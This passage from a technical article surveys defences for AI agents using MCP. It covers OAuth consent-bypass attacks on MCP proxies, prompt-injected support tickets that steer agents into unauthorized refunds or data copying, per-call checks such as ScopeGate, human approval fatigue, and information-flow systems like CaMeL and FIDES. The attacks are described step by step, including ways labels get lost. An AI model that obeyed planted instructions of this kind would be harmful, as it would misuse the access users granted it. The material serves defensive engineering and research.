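4. She clicks it. The proxy forwards her browser to the authorization server, again under the name `mcp-proxy`.
5. The authorization server finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
6. The authorization server sends her browser back to the proxy. The proxy creates a code for the attacker's client and sends it to his redirect address.
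7. He exchanges the code for an access token and uses the proxy as if he were her.

The proxy is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it acts for the attacker using the consent the user gave for her own agent. PKCE doesn't help, since the attacker's client started the login and has the secret. Checking the audience doesn't help either, because the token the attacker ends up with was issued for the proxy.

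The attack requires all four of these conditions:

- The proxy uses one fixed identifier with the other service's authorization server.
- Clients can register themselves with the proxy.
- The authorization server remembers the user's consent in a cookie.
- The proxy doesn't ask for the user's consent to each client before forwarding her.

The fix that MCP requires addresses only one of the attack's conditions, the missing consent. The proxy must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before forwarding the user's browser to the authorization server. If a client is new, the proxy must show the user the client's name, the permissions it wants and the redirect address. The company can leave the other conditions in place, which matters because a proxy's developers may not control the authorization server. The staff member can still approve the attacker's client by mistake,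 but she at least sees an unfamiliar name and website first.

Obsidian found that an attacker can bypass the proxy's consent page if it is the only safeguard. The attacker starts a login and approves his own client. The proxy redirects his browser to the authorization server, but he copies that address and sends it to the staff member. When she opens it, she never sees the proxy's consent page, and the authorization server still has her earlier consent on record. The proxy must therefore ensure that the same browser approves the client and finishes the login. MCP's rules require it to store a random value in the browser only after the approval, and to reject any login that comes back without that value.

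An attacker who controls another subdomain of the company's website may be able to plant his own copy of this value in her browser. Obsidian showed how this could work against the website builder Wix by simulating a compromised subdomain on its own machine, but it did not find a real one. MCP now requires proxies that track consent in cookies to give those cookies names beginning with `__Host-`. Browsers won't let one subdomain set such a cookie for another.

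These weaknesses existed in working products. The payment company Square had a consent page on its MCP server but did not tie the approval to a browser. In Obsidian's demonstration, one click by a user who had previously connected to the server gave the attacker access to her Square account, including transactions and bank details. Square then restricted the redirect addresses that new clients could register, but clients already registered, including malicious ones, could still exploit the flaw. Another company, which Obsidian does not name, asked for no consent and passed tokens through, so a stolen token also worked directly on its API. Obsidian reported its findings in July and August 2025 and says the companies fixed the flaws in late September. Obsidian sells security products for such services, but it describes the Square attack step by step, and someone else had already reported the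 same flaw to Square.

A developer can easily end up with client self-registration but no consent dialog. In the sample code in Cloudflare's *Securing MCP server*, one line sets up an address where clients register themselves. The guide says developers whose servers forward users to another login service must build the consent dialog themselves.

### Five versions of the rules

MCP names its revisions by date. These were the main changes to authorization:

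| Revision | What changed | Weakness it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | First release, with no authorization framework | None |
| 2025-03-26 | A framework based on OAuth, with PKCE for all clients | Servers had no standard way to require a login |
| 2025-06-18 | Clients must name the server each token is for | Malicious servers could collect tokens that worked elsewhere |
| 2025-11-25 | Clients can identify themselves with a published document, and request extra permissions when they need them | Anyone could register a client under any name, and tokens often carried more permissions than necessary |
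| 2026-07-28 | Clients check which authorization server sent a code, and self-registration is deprecated | A client could send a code to the wrong authorization server |

Model Context Protocol (2025) lists an authorization framework first among the major changes of March 2025. It let an MCP server issue its own tokens and recommended that clients register themselves, because they can't know every server in advance.

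The March rules from Model Context Protocol (2025) also described the proxy design, in which a server logs its users in through a third party and issues its own tokens to clients. The rules didn't require consent for each client. They did require servers to validate redirect addresses, but that wouldn't have stopped the attacker in the example, because he had registered his address himself.

In June, MCP stopped requiring its servers to issue tokens or log users in (Parecki, 2025). An MCP server now tells clients which authorization server to use, and a malicious server can name one that belongs to an honest company. The client then gets a token from that company and sends it to the malicious server. The `resource` field in the client's token request makes the malicious server the token's audience, so the company's own servers should reject the token.

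The November revision made published documents the preferred way for unfamiliar clients to identify themselves. A client's identifier is a web address on its publisher's site, and the document at that address lists the client's permitted redirect addresses. An attacker who uses a well-known client's identifier therefore can't have the authorization code sent to his own website. He may still get it if he has a program running on the user's machine, because many desktop clients receive their codes there. The revision warns that this attack is difficult to detect.

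An attacker can also publish a document for their own client, so a proxy that accepts such clients still needs the user's consent for each client. Obsidian expects a more indirect benefit, because it thinks companies will now build MCP support into their own services and so no longer need proxies.

The same revision lets a server refuse a call and identify the missing permission, so a client doesn't have to request every permission at the start. But if a server doesn't specify which permissions it needs at the first login, the client requests every permission on the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to contain only the minimum, but nothing makes a server's developers keep it short.

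The check added in July 2026 prevents a mix-up attack. Suppose the staff member connects her agent to an attacker's MCP server, which has its own authorization server. When she starts to log in, the attacker's authorization server redirects her browser to the payment company's. She recognizes both the company and her own agent, so she agrees. The payment company sends a code to her client. The client wrongly treats the code as coming from the attacker's authorization server, where the login began, and sends it there to exchange for a token. The attacker now has a code for her payment account.

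Under the internet standard RFC 9207, an authorization server includes its own name when it sends a code. The client compares this with the name it recorded at the start of the login and stops if they differ. Model Context Protocol (2026) says this fixes the vulnerability, but the check works only if the payment company's authorization server sends its name. It only recommends that authorization servers do so, and requires clients to check the name when it is present.

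Clients must also keep credentials from different authorization servers separate, and the Model Context Protocol requires them to register again when a server changes its authorization server. Otherwise, a server could switch to an attacker's authorization server and receive a secret that the client used with the old one. Dynamic registration still works, but the maintainers intend to remove it in a later version, and their policy gives developers at least twelve months' notice.

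### What deployed servers do

A new revision helps only once clients and servers adopt it. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (January 2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than November's. After the November revision, Obsidian tested 78 MCP authorization servers and found that three supported the new client documents. Obsidian doesn't explain how it chose these servers or the 660 endpoints it tested for self-registration, so the percentages may not hold more widely. Neither count measures how many servers check a token's audience. The November rules leave authorization optional, so a server that requires no token can still conform to the protocol.

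Checking tokens properly is also only part of keeping customers' data separate. Asana, which makes project-management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it found a bug that could show one organisation's data to users from another, and took the server offline. UpGuard (2025) reports that the bug seems to have been there from the start and that Asana notified customers on 16 June. According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers, and the data at risk included tasks, comments and uploaded files.

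UpGuard found no indication that anyone had exploited the bug or seen another organisation's data. But Asana asked customers to review what they had accessed and delete anything that wasn't theirs, so it evidently couldn't rule either out. Neither account describes the coding error, so neither supports blaming a missing audience check. Asana's customers were using the intended server, so their tokens would probably have passed such a check.

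A server with many customers also has to check that each record belongs to the caller's organisation. MCP's rule about checking shopping basket identifiers covers part of this, and its current guidance suggests storing each basket under the user identity taken from the verified token.

### The NSA's guidance

America's National Security Agency (NSA) warned organisations in May 2026 that MCP's security depends more on careful implementation than on the protocol. The agency writes in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that many implementations omit authentication entirely, and that those with it often don't distinguish between users who may read data and users who may change or delete it. It gives no figures for either claim.

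The NSA overstates one criticism when it says the core specification makes no requirements about how tokens expire and how clients renew them. The November 2025 rules, which the NSA cites, require servers to reject expired tokens. They also require authorization servers to replace refresh tokens (which clients use to get new access tokens) for clients that can't keep a secret. The agency is right that much remains optional. For example, the rules only recommend short-lived access tokens, so a thief may be able to use a stolen one for a long time.

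The NSA also recommends that organisations scan their own networks for MCP servers that don't require a login, keep tools that handle sensitive data separate from public ones, and log every tool call with its exact arguments and the identities involved. It suggests signing each message and giving it an expiry time, which would stop an attacker from altering a refund request or resending an old one.

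The agency wrote its guidance before the July 2026 revision, so its warnings about stolen session identifiers apply mainly to servers that still use the older versions. Its concern about broad permissions still applies. The guidance describes how users of GitHub's MCP server gave tools access to all their repositories, public and private, which was far more than the task required. A malicious or compromised tool could then use this validly granted access to copy private material into a public repository.

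### What a valid token leaves open

Suppose the shop's refund server performs every check MCP requires. The staff member has approved this client, the right authorization server issued the token, and the token names the refund server. If ticket 4127 then leads the model to refund somebody else's order, the client sends the request with the same token it would use for a legitimate one.

Willison (2025) describes how the security company Cato demonstrated this problem against the software company Atlassian's MCP server. An outsider can write a support ticket that leads an employee's AI tool to copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. The outsider doesn't need to steal the employee's token because the AI tool already uses it.

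Narrower permissions reduce the damage, but the shop's agent needs permission to issue refunds, and a general refund permission covers every order. As *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec* argues, OAuth lets a user delegate access, but each action needs a separate check on whether it should go ahead. The staff member consented when she connected the agent, perhaps weeks before ticket 4127 arrived, so the token can't show that she asked for this refund.

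## Authorizing each tool call outside the model

When the shop gave its agent `issue_refund`, it decided that the agent may pay refunds, but left open whether it may pay €4,000 on a stranger's order. That depends on the call's arguments, which don't exist until the model produces them. The schema checks only their form. Unless other software decides whether the call may go ahead with these values, the model's proposal in effect authorizes it.

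### What three frameworks check

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, looked for such a decision in three popular toolkits for building agents. In his June 2026 audit, he read fixed versions of the public code so that others can repeat the work. He followed each call from the model's output to the tool to see whether anything on the way checked the actual values and refused the call if it couldn't approve them.

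| Software | Version examined | What it checks by default | Why its other controls don't fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Commits 00ad96c and bdb323e | That the tool exists and, in common cases, that the arguments have the right form | Callbacks can observe a call but can't reliably veto it |
| LlamaIndex | v0.14.23, commit 520aa4e | That the tool exists | A person approves a call only if the tool's author wrote that step |
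| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Commits 0b4961f and f54c9e6 | That the developer has enabled this kind of action | A restricted key limits the kind of operation, but not the amount or the customer |

None of the three checked the values by default. Mellafe Zuvic showed this in LangChain with a pretend merchant and a fixed tool call in place of a misled model's output. LangChain ran the call, which changed the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. A companion program did the same in LlamaIndex.

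He doesn't call this a vulnerability in any of the products, since they openly leave the decision to developers. A developer may already have written a refund tool that looks up the order and compares the amount, so the audit doesn't show how many working agents lack such a check. It also covers only public code, so it doesn't show what checks, if any, Stripe's own remote MCP server makes.

The missing check matters more if models often propose bad calls. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic planted instructions that presented an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, which a company might choose for high-volume work, attempted the action at a mean rate of 0.603, compared with 0.189 for the 15 flagship models. The test ran in a sandbox with fake secrets and unreachable destinations, so these are rates of attempts, not of successful theft.

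The rates behind these averages also varied widely with the model and the wording of the attack. GPT-4o mini, an old model, attempted the action every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. Mistral Large's rate rose from 0.027 with a crude instruction to 0.459 with one that seemed to fit the task. One person wrote all the attacks, so other attacks could produce quite different averages.

### ScopeGate

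Mellafe Zuvic also wrote a check, called ScopeGate, that sits between the model and the tools. It contains no language model. In simplified form, it works like this:

```python
def decide(call, context, policy):
    try:
        rule = policy.tools.get(call.name)
        if rule is None:
            return DENY                      # scope
        for name, allowed in rule.allowed_args.items():
            if call.args[name] not in allowed:
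                return DENY                  # allowed values
        if rule.money:
            amount = call.args[rule.amount_field]
            if not (isfinite(amount) and 0 <= amount <= rule.ceiling):
                return DENY                  # money ceiling
        if rule.needs_key and not context.idempotency_key:
            return DENY                      # idempotency
        return ALLOW
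    except Exception:
        return DENY                          # default deny
```

The policy lists the tools the agent may use and, for each tool, the permitted values of certain arguments. A tool that moves money also has a limit on the amount. The published algorithm also checks for an idempotency key, an identifier for one intended operation that lets a payment service detect a repeated request, such as one from an agent stuck in a loop, and avoid paying twice. The algorithm checks only that the key is present, so the payment service must still record the keys it has received. ScopeGate denies any call that fails a test or causes an error.

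A default-deny policy blocks tools it doesn't list, but it may not restrict the arguments to the tools it allows. If it lists `issue_refund` without restricting the order number, it accepts any order number. The refund ceiling also applies to each call separately, so an agent could issue ten refunds just below it.

An early version of ScopeGate had a bug that made its check fail open, meaning that it admitted what it should have refused. Computers have a special value called "not a number", or NaN, for results such as zero divided by zero. Any comparison of size with NaN is false, so a program that refuses only amounts greater than 200 lets NaN through. The repaired version works like the club's guest list rather than its list of banned people. It accepts only a finite number between zero and the ceiling, so it refuses NaN.

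### Who writes the policy

The policy must not come from the model. If the shop let the model add accounts to the approved list, a ticket that got the model to pay an attacker could also get it to approve the attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires the company to take every list and ceiling from data it controls, and to keep them unchanged throughout a conversation. He rules out model output at every stage, even when the company first drafts the policy, because an attacker might have tampered with the model, in which case its output would never be safe to use.

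The check must also cover every route to the tool, as complete mediation requires. It then stops forged tool calls too. Surapani and colleagues compare several places to put such checks. They find that software near the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while the service that holds the resource can enforce a refusal but may receive only a credential. They recommend checks at several layers. In the shop's case, the refund server can look up order 88213 but may not receive the number of the ticket the agent is handling. The shop's harness could send that number with each call in a form the model can't alter, and the refund server could use it to find the customer.

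### What the tests establish

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 predetermined ways to get around ScopeGate, including invisible characters, lookalike letters, misspelled tool names and odd amounts. None worked against the repaired version. He then gave another model, GLM-5.2, 40 rounds to get past ScopeGate and told it why each call had failed. It made 29 unauthorized attempts, and ScopeGate denied them all. Nine other calls were malformed, and the remaining two were harmless and allowed.

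He worked alone, wrote both the defence and the 48 attacks, and used simulated payments. Forty rounds is also a small number for an attacker. But the results are believable, because comparing an account number with a short list is simple, and anyone can read the code that does it. The tests mainly show that the code has no obvious mistake like the NaN bug.

These results provide less evidence about whether the policy is practical for a business. ScopeGate wrongly refused none of ten legitimate calls. Even if those ten were a random sample of real work, the result would be compatible with wrongly refusing a quarter of legitimate calls. The shop would probably turn off the check at a much lower rate of wrongful refusals.

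### A ceiling of $200

Suppose the shop opens an American branch, where `issue_refund` takes an order number, an amount in dollars and the account to pay. The branch's policy allows refunds of up to $200 to any customer's account, because any customer might be owed one. A customer who paid $60 for a toaster hides instructions in a ticket, and the model follows them.

The model first proposes a $900 refund to an account unknown to the shop. ScopeGate denies it because the account isn't on the list. Even if the account had been on the list, the ceiling would have stopped the call.

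The model then proposes a $150 refund to an accomplice who once bought a lamp from the shop. The refund goes through because the tool and the account are on the list, the amount is below the ceiling, and the harness has supplied a key. These checks accept values that would be valid for some ticket, even if they are wrong for this one.

To stop it, the shop has to bind the policy to the current ticket. When a staff member opens the ticket, ordinary software finds the order from the login the customer used, without relying on the ticket's text. It then writes a policy for this conversation alone:

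| Proposed refund | Policy for the whole branch | Policy for this ticket |
|---|---|---|
| $900 to an unknown account | Denied | Denied |
| $150 to another customer's account | Allowed | Denied |
| $60 to the customer who bought the toaster | Allowed | Allowed |

This limits the agent much as a capability for one refund would. The customer can still get $60 back for a toaster that works, because the policy contains no information about the toaster.

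SC Media's *After the identity fix* suggests tying calls to the user's request with a signed digest. Software outside the model computes a hash of the request and the operation needed to fulfill it, and the tool refuses any other operation. If a user asked only for a document summary, hidden text in the document couldn't make the agent change a customer's email address. But if the digest records only that the operation is a refund, it will also match the $150 payment. The digest would have to include the order, the account and the amount.

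### Passing authority to another agent

An agent that gives part of its work to another agent should pass on only the authority that part needs. Suppose a coordinating agent can read ticket 4127, look up the customer and refund €40. If it asks a second agent to summarize the complaint, that agent needs only permission to read the ticket. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) states this as a general rule, and several proposals from the same year describe how to enforce it.

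Muruaga represents an agent's authority as a set of resources $R$, actions $A$ and kinds of data $D$, together with a set $X$ of combinations of actions that it may not perform in one session. When one agent delegates to another, software outside both agents combines the first agent's authority with the limits for the second agent's role:

$$R' = R \cap R_{\text{role}}, \quad A' = A \cap A_{\text{role}}, \quad D' = D \cap D_{\text{role}}, \quad X' = X \cup X_{\text{role}}$$

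Here $R'$, $A'$, $D'$ and $X'$ describe the second agent. It gets only the resources, actions and data that both the first agent's authority and the second agent's role allow, and it inherits the prohibitions from both. Delegation therefore can't increase authority. Budgets carry over too. If a session allows one irreversible action and the first agent has already paid a refund, the second can't pay another.

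*DelegateGuard* (2026) adds the purpose of the work and the places where an agent may send its results. In its example, an agent allowed to summarize a confidential contract delegates the formatting to a second agent, which is allowed to send the result only to the user. An attempt to add an outside web address as a destination fails during delegation, before the second agent receives anything.

A service also needs to verify that an agent's authority came from the agents above it. In *AgentCap* (2026), each agent signs the narrower permission it passes on. Before accepting each call, software checks the whole chain back to the original grant, including whether anyone has revoked a link. It doesn't rely on earlier results, so if the shop withdraws the coordinating agent's permission, every permission derived from it stops working.

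Narrowing an agent's authority does not check the arguments in each call. Muruaga tested his system on a public set of 1,054 attacks. With a complete list of forbidden combinations, such as reading private data and then sending a message outside, the success rate of data theft attacks fell from 100% to zero. Removing one pair from the list raised it to 39.9%. Among direct-harm attacks, 60.4% still succeeded, because a single permitted action with bad arguments was enough. ScopeGate checks those arguments but doesn't remember earlier calls, so a company would have reason to use both systems.

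Narrowing also doesn't stop one agent from misleading another. If ticket 4127 misleads the agent that summarizes it, its false summary can still lead the coordinating agent to pay a refund.

### Asking a person

Many agent harnesses leave the decision to a person, who allows or denies each call when prompted. A person can notice things that no policy mentions, but only if the prompt shows them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed 15 deployed systems and found that most request approval for individual commands or tool calls. A command may reveal little about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever is in that file. The paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them,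 the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given the user enough information.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether better prompts help. In their main example, a user lets an agent send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoices into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so the user needs to know how the agent made the file.

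Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
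| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The advantage of the consequence statement over the log could be due to chance, since Hossain and colleagues tested only 20 people in each group. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They were probably more alert than users at work, because half the requests they saw were bad.

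Nearly all requests at work are harmless, and people get used to saying yes. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. The high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe, but the rejected plans show that users can refuse when they have something meaningful to read.

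Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was defending its decision to make the classifier the default. Still, the gap is large, and the decline over a session is consistent with reviewers getting tired.

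People describe themselves as more careful than this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, and 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully. A third said that they skim them, a fifth that they approve by default, and a third that they have become less careful over time. One interviewee said that if he has to click something every ten seconds, the agent no longer saves him time.

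Approval works better when the software asks for it rarely and shows what will happen. For a refund, the prompt could show the order, the amount, the account and whether they match the ticket. The approval must also apply only to the call the person saw. Muruaga's approvals, like Vercel's one-time permissions, cover one exact call and can't be reused.

### Open-ended tasks

A serious objection to fixed policies is that people use agents for tasks whose steps they can't list in advance. Someone who asks an agent to arrange a trip doesn't know which hotels, airlines and websites the agent will need to use. A policy strict enough to stop attacks will also block useful work.

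There is evidence for the first half of this claim. When Muruaga tested his system on ordinary tasks under attack, the agent's completion rate was 13.9 percentage points lower than without the system. The drop was 8.6 points when he simulated a person approving the actions that needed approval. A company might accept such a drop for payments but not for research.

However, a policy only has to cover the actions that could do serious harm, such as paying, deleting and sending data outside, and these are far fewer than all the actions a task might involve. It could let the travel agent search any hotel but require permission to pay. In Muruaga's tests, an office assistant with 32 tools needed seven forbidden pairs of actions and eight longer sequences.

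Users could also write rules for such actions, but Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found little benefit. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day in which it sometimes went beyond its task. Those asked to approve each action let through 40.3% of the excessive ones. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which only postponed the decision until they were busy, and then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Not every approval was a mistake, because some of these actions were arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

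A model could instead write a policy for each task. Surapani and colleagues describe early systems that do this and warn that a manipulated request could produce too broad a policy. The danger is smaller if the model sees only the user's own request and writes the policy before the agent reads anything from outside. Mellafe Zuvic's rule would forbid even this. The rule seems reasonable for a refund, because the shop's records already contain the limits, but too strict for a trip, which may otherwise have no policy at all.

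The objection is strongest for coding agents. The argument of a shell command can be a whole program, so no list of permitted values can separate the safe ones from the dangerous ones. Anthropic found that many users had written rules letting any Python program run without asking for approval, which permits almost anything. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. The classifier is less work, but it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. The objection is weaker for a refund, because the shop can check the order, amount and account exactly.

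## Tracking where each value came from

ScopeGate can stop a refund to the wrong account only if the shop already has a list of the right ones. For many tasks nobody has such a list, but software can still record where each value came from and prevent an outsider's text from deciding certain things. In an example from Siu and colleagues, the same instruction to delete a file is a legitimate clean-up in one situation and an attack in another, so a filter that looks only at the words can't tell the two apart.

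### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control attaches a label to each value and updates the labels as a program copies and combines values. Computer scientists have studied it since the 1970s, and Rajani and colleagues' proof about confused deputies relies on the same kind of tracking. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents with two kinds of label. One shows whether an outsider could have influenced a value, and the other lists who may read it. The shop's labels might look like this:

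| Value | Influence | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The staff member's request | Trusted | Staff |
| The text of ticket 4127 | Untrusted | Staff, this customer |
| The customer's account number in the shop's records | Trusted | Staff, this customer |
| The shop's notes on suspected fraud | Trusted | Staff |
| A summary of the ticket and the fraud notes | Untrusted | Staff |

The labels on the summary follow from a general rule. If a program combines $x$ and $y$ into $z$, then

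$$t_z = t_x \sqcup t_y, \qquad R_z = R_x \cap R_y.$$

Here $t$ is the trust label, and $\sqcup$ gives "trusted" only if both inputs are trusted. $R$ is the set of permitted readers, so only people who may read both inputs may read the result.

Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a policy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, consider two policies enough for most practical cases. One allows an action only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data. The other allows the agent to send data only to people already allowed to read it. A tool that sends data out only has to satisfy one. A staff member can therefore tell the agent to send the fraud notes to the police, but a hostile ticket can't make it send them to the customer.

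Language models make this harder because anything in a model's context may affect its output, so the software must give the output the combined label of the whole context. Once the agent has read ticket 4127, every later call counts as untrusted, including the legitimate refund.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, avoids this by keeping outside text away from the model that plans. It develops Willison's earlier idea of dividing the work between two models. A privileged model chooses the tool calls but never sees untrusted data, and a quarantined model reads that data but can't call tools.

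Suppose `issue_refund` takes an account to pay, as in the shop's American branch, and ticket 4127 asks for the €40 to go to a new account. A staff member tells the agent to refund the customer as the ticket asks. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain, the privileged model expresses its plan as a Python program. In simplified form, it might be:

```python
ticket = read_ticket("4127")
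order = lookup_customer(ticket.customer_id).order
account = quarantined_model(
    "Which account does the customer want us to pay?", ticket.text)
issue_refund(order.id, order.price, account)
```

CaMeL then handles the refund as follows:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the staff member's request and the tool descriptions, before anyone has opened the ticket.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, calls `read_ticket`. It labels the text untrusted and the customer number trusted, because the number comes from the customer's login.
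3. The quarantined model reads the text and returns an account number. If the ticket also tells it to email the customer list to someone, it has no tool for doing so.
4. The interpreter labels the account number untrusted because it came from untrusted text.
5. Before running `issue_refund`, the interpreter checks the policy, which requires a trusted account. It blocks the refund or asks the staff member to approve it.

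If the program had taken the account from the shop's records, the refund would have gone through. The label records only that the new account came from the ticket, so CaMeL also blocks the refund for an honest customer who has changed banks.

CaMeL protects the shop in two ways. The ticket can't add a step to a finished program, and the policy check limits what the existing steps may do with the ticket's contents. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) estimated how much each protection contributes in *The LLMbda Calculus*, using 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call that a program for the user's task would never contain, so only the other 47 tested the policy check.

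### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Those combinations come from AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for such defences. It has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack settings. Testers plant instructions in the material the agent reads, then count how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

Other groups have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo and found that it stops nearly every attack but fails to complete many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which had to adapt CaMeL to fit its test, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The rival system that *SecureClaw* presents completed 59. Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times each with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. With the checks on, no attack succeeded in any run that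 finished.

Some of CaMeL's drawbacks come from planning in advance, even without a policy. Peters-Gill and colleagues turned off its policy checks and compared it with undefended agents on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for several agents working together. CaMeL's completion rate was 21.6 percentage points lower on average across five models, and 13.4 points lower for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's results before seeing any, so the testers first had to document the format of every tool's output.

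The security scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Peters-Gill and colleagues also built a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, and none of its 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without a defence. They warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might. CaMeL's protection depends mainly on its design, and a benchmark can only show whether that design has obvious mistakes.

AgentDojo may also understate how much defences reduce an agent's ability to complete tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on tasks that change more as the agent works. Under attack, Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, completed about 80% of the tasks on AgentDojo but only 53.4% of those in AgentDyn. SecAlign doesn't track labels, but a system that plans everything in advance would probably do even worse on changing tasks.

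### FIDES and its successors

Microsoft's FIDES lets its planning model work one step at a time and read trusted results as they arrive. FIDES replaces each untrusted value with the name of a variable. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents, or have a quarantined model extract something from it. The planning model can also open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and the policy restricts its later tool calls.

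Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with labels and checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the unprotected agent, 21 against FIDES with its checks off, and none with them on. FIDES usually lost fewer tasks than an ordinary agent with labels, because reading one untrusted value didn't taint everything that followed. Travel tasks were the exception. The policy let many travel tools run even after the agent had read untrusted data, so hiding values didn't help and gave GPT-4o more to get wrong. With OpenAI's o1, a better reasoner, FIDES completed 68%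 of the travel tasks.

In February 2026 Kolluri and colleagues, including several of the FIDES researchers, described a successor, Prudentia. Its planning model is given the policies and the labels, so it can look for a plan that the policies allow. The researchers argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because real products already ask a person to approve important actions. They therefore measured the share of AgentDojo tasks each agent could finish without any approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action finished 24.3%, FIDES 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%.

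To make the tracking itself trustworthy, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language in which every value carries a label, and used proof-checking software to verify that labels can't get lost. Their agent, Randori, first runs its program in an artificial environment, so it can correct mistakes before any untrusted data arrives. Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. It scored higher partly because its programs can mark certain untrusted values as acceptable, which the researchers call endorsement.

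*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) also relaxes the separation between the two models. Its helper agent can keep using tools after reading untrusted data, as long as the labels permit each call. Garby and colleagues report that it resisted all 105 Slack attacks but completed only 8 of 21 tasks with its policies on, down from 15 without them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions, so more flexible tracking evidently doesn't help much when the policy forbids what the task requires.

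### Where labels get lost

A label protects a value only as far as the software tracks it. Garby and colleagues found several gaps in CaMeL's interpreter. In one, a program can reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. Suppose it sets `rich` to true, changes it to false if the user's bank balance is low, and then sends an email if `rich` is still true. When the balance is high, the program never reaches the line that changes `rich`, so CaMeL doesn't label the variable secret, and the email reveals that the balance is high. An outsider would need luck to exploit this because he doesn't write the program. Another gap seems more likely to matter in practice, because programs often insert values into longer pieces of text. When the inserted value was untrusted, CaMeL treated the resulting text as trusted.

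Labels can also disappear when one agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave three agents CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of some job applications on Slack. One agent read the applications from a database that contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent put the resulting summary into a sentence addressed to the messaging agent. Each agent kept to its own plan, but the messaging agent treated the sentence as its user's request, wrote a program that followed the planted instruction, and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

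Their repair, multi-CaMeL, lets one agent address another with something like a parameterized query. The instruction travels in one field and untrusted values in another, which is never passed to the receiving agent's privileged model. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, running CaMeL separately on each agent let through 0.5% of attacks with GPT-4.1 and 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while multi-CaMeL let through none. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average. With the same arrangement, the shop's payments agent could tell that an order number came from a ticket.

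CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia all trust tool descriptions, so a poisoned description goes straight to the planning model. If the description of `track_parcel` says to include the customer's whole record, the resulting plan counts as trusted and the policy may allow the record to be sent. *PACE* (2026) addresses systems where such untrusted text reaches the planning model. It checks the user's request, the proposed call and the sources of the call's values just before the call takes effect.

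### Limits on a whole session

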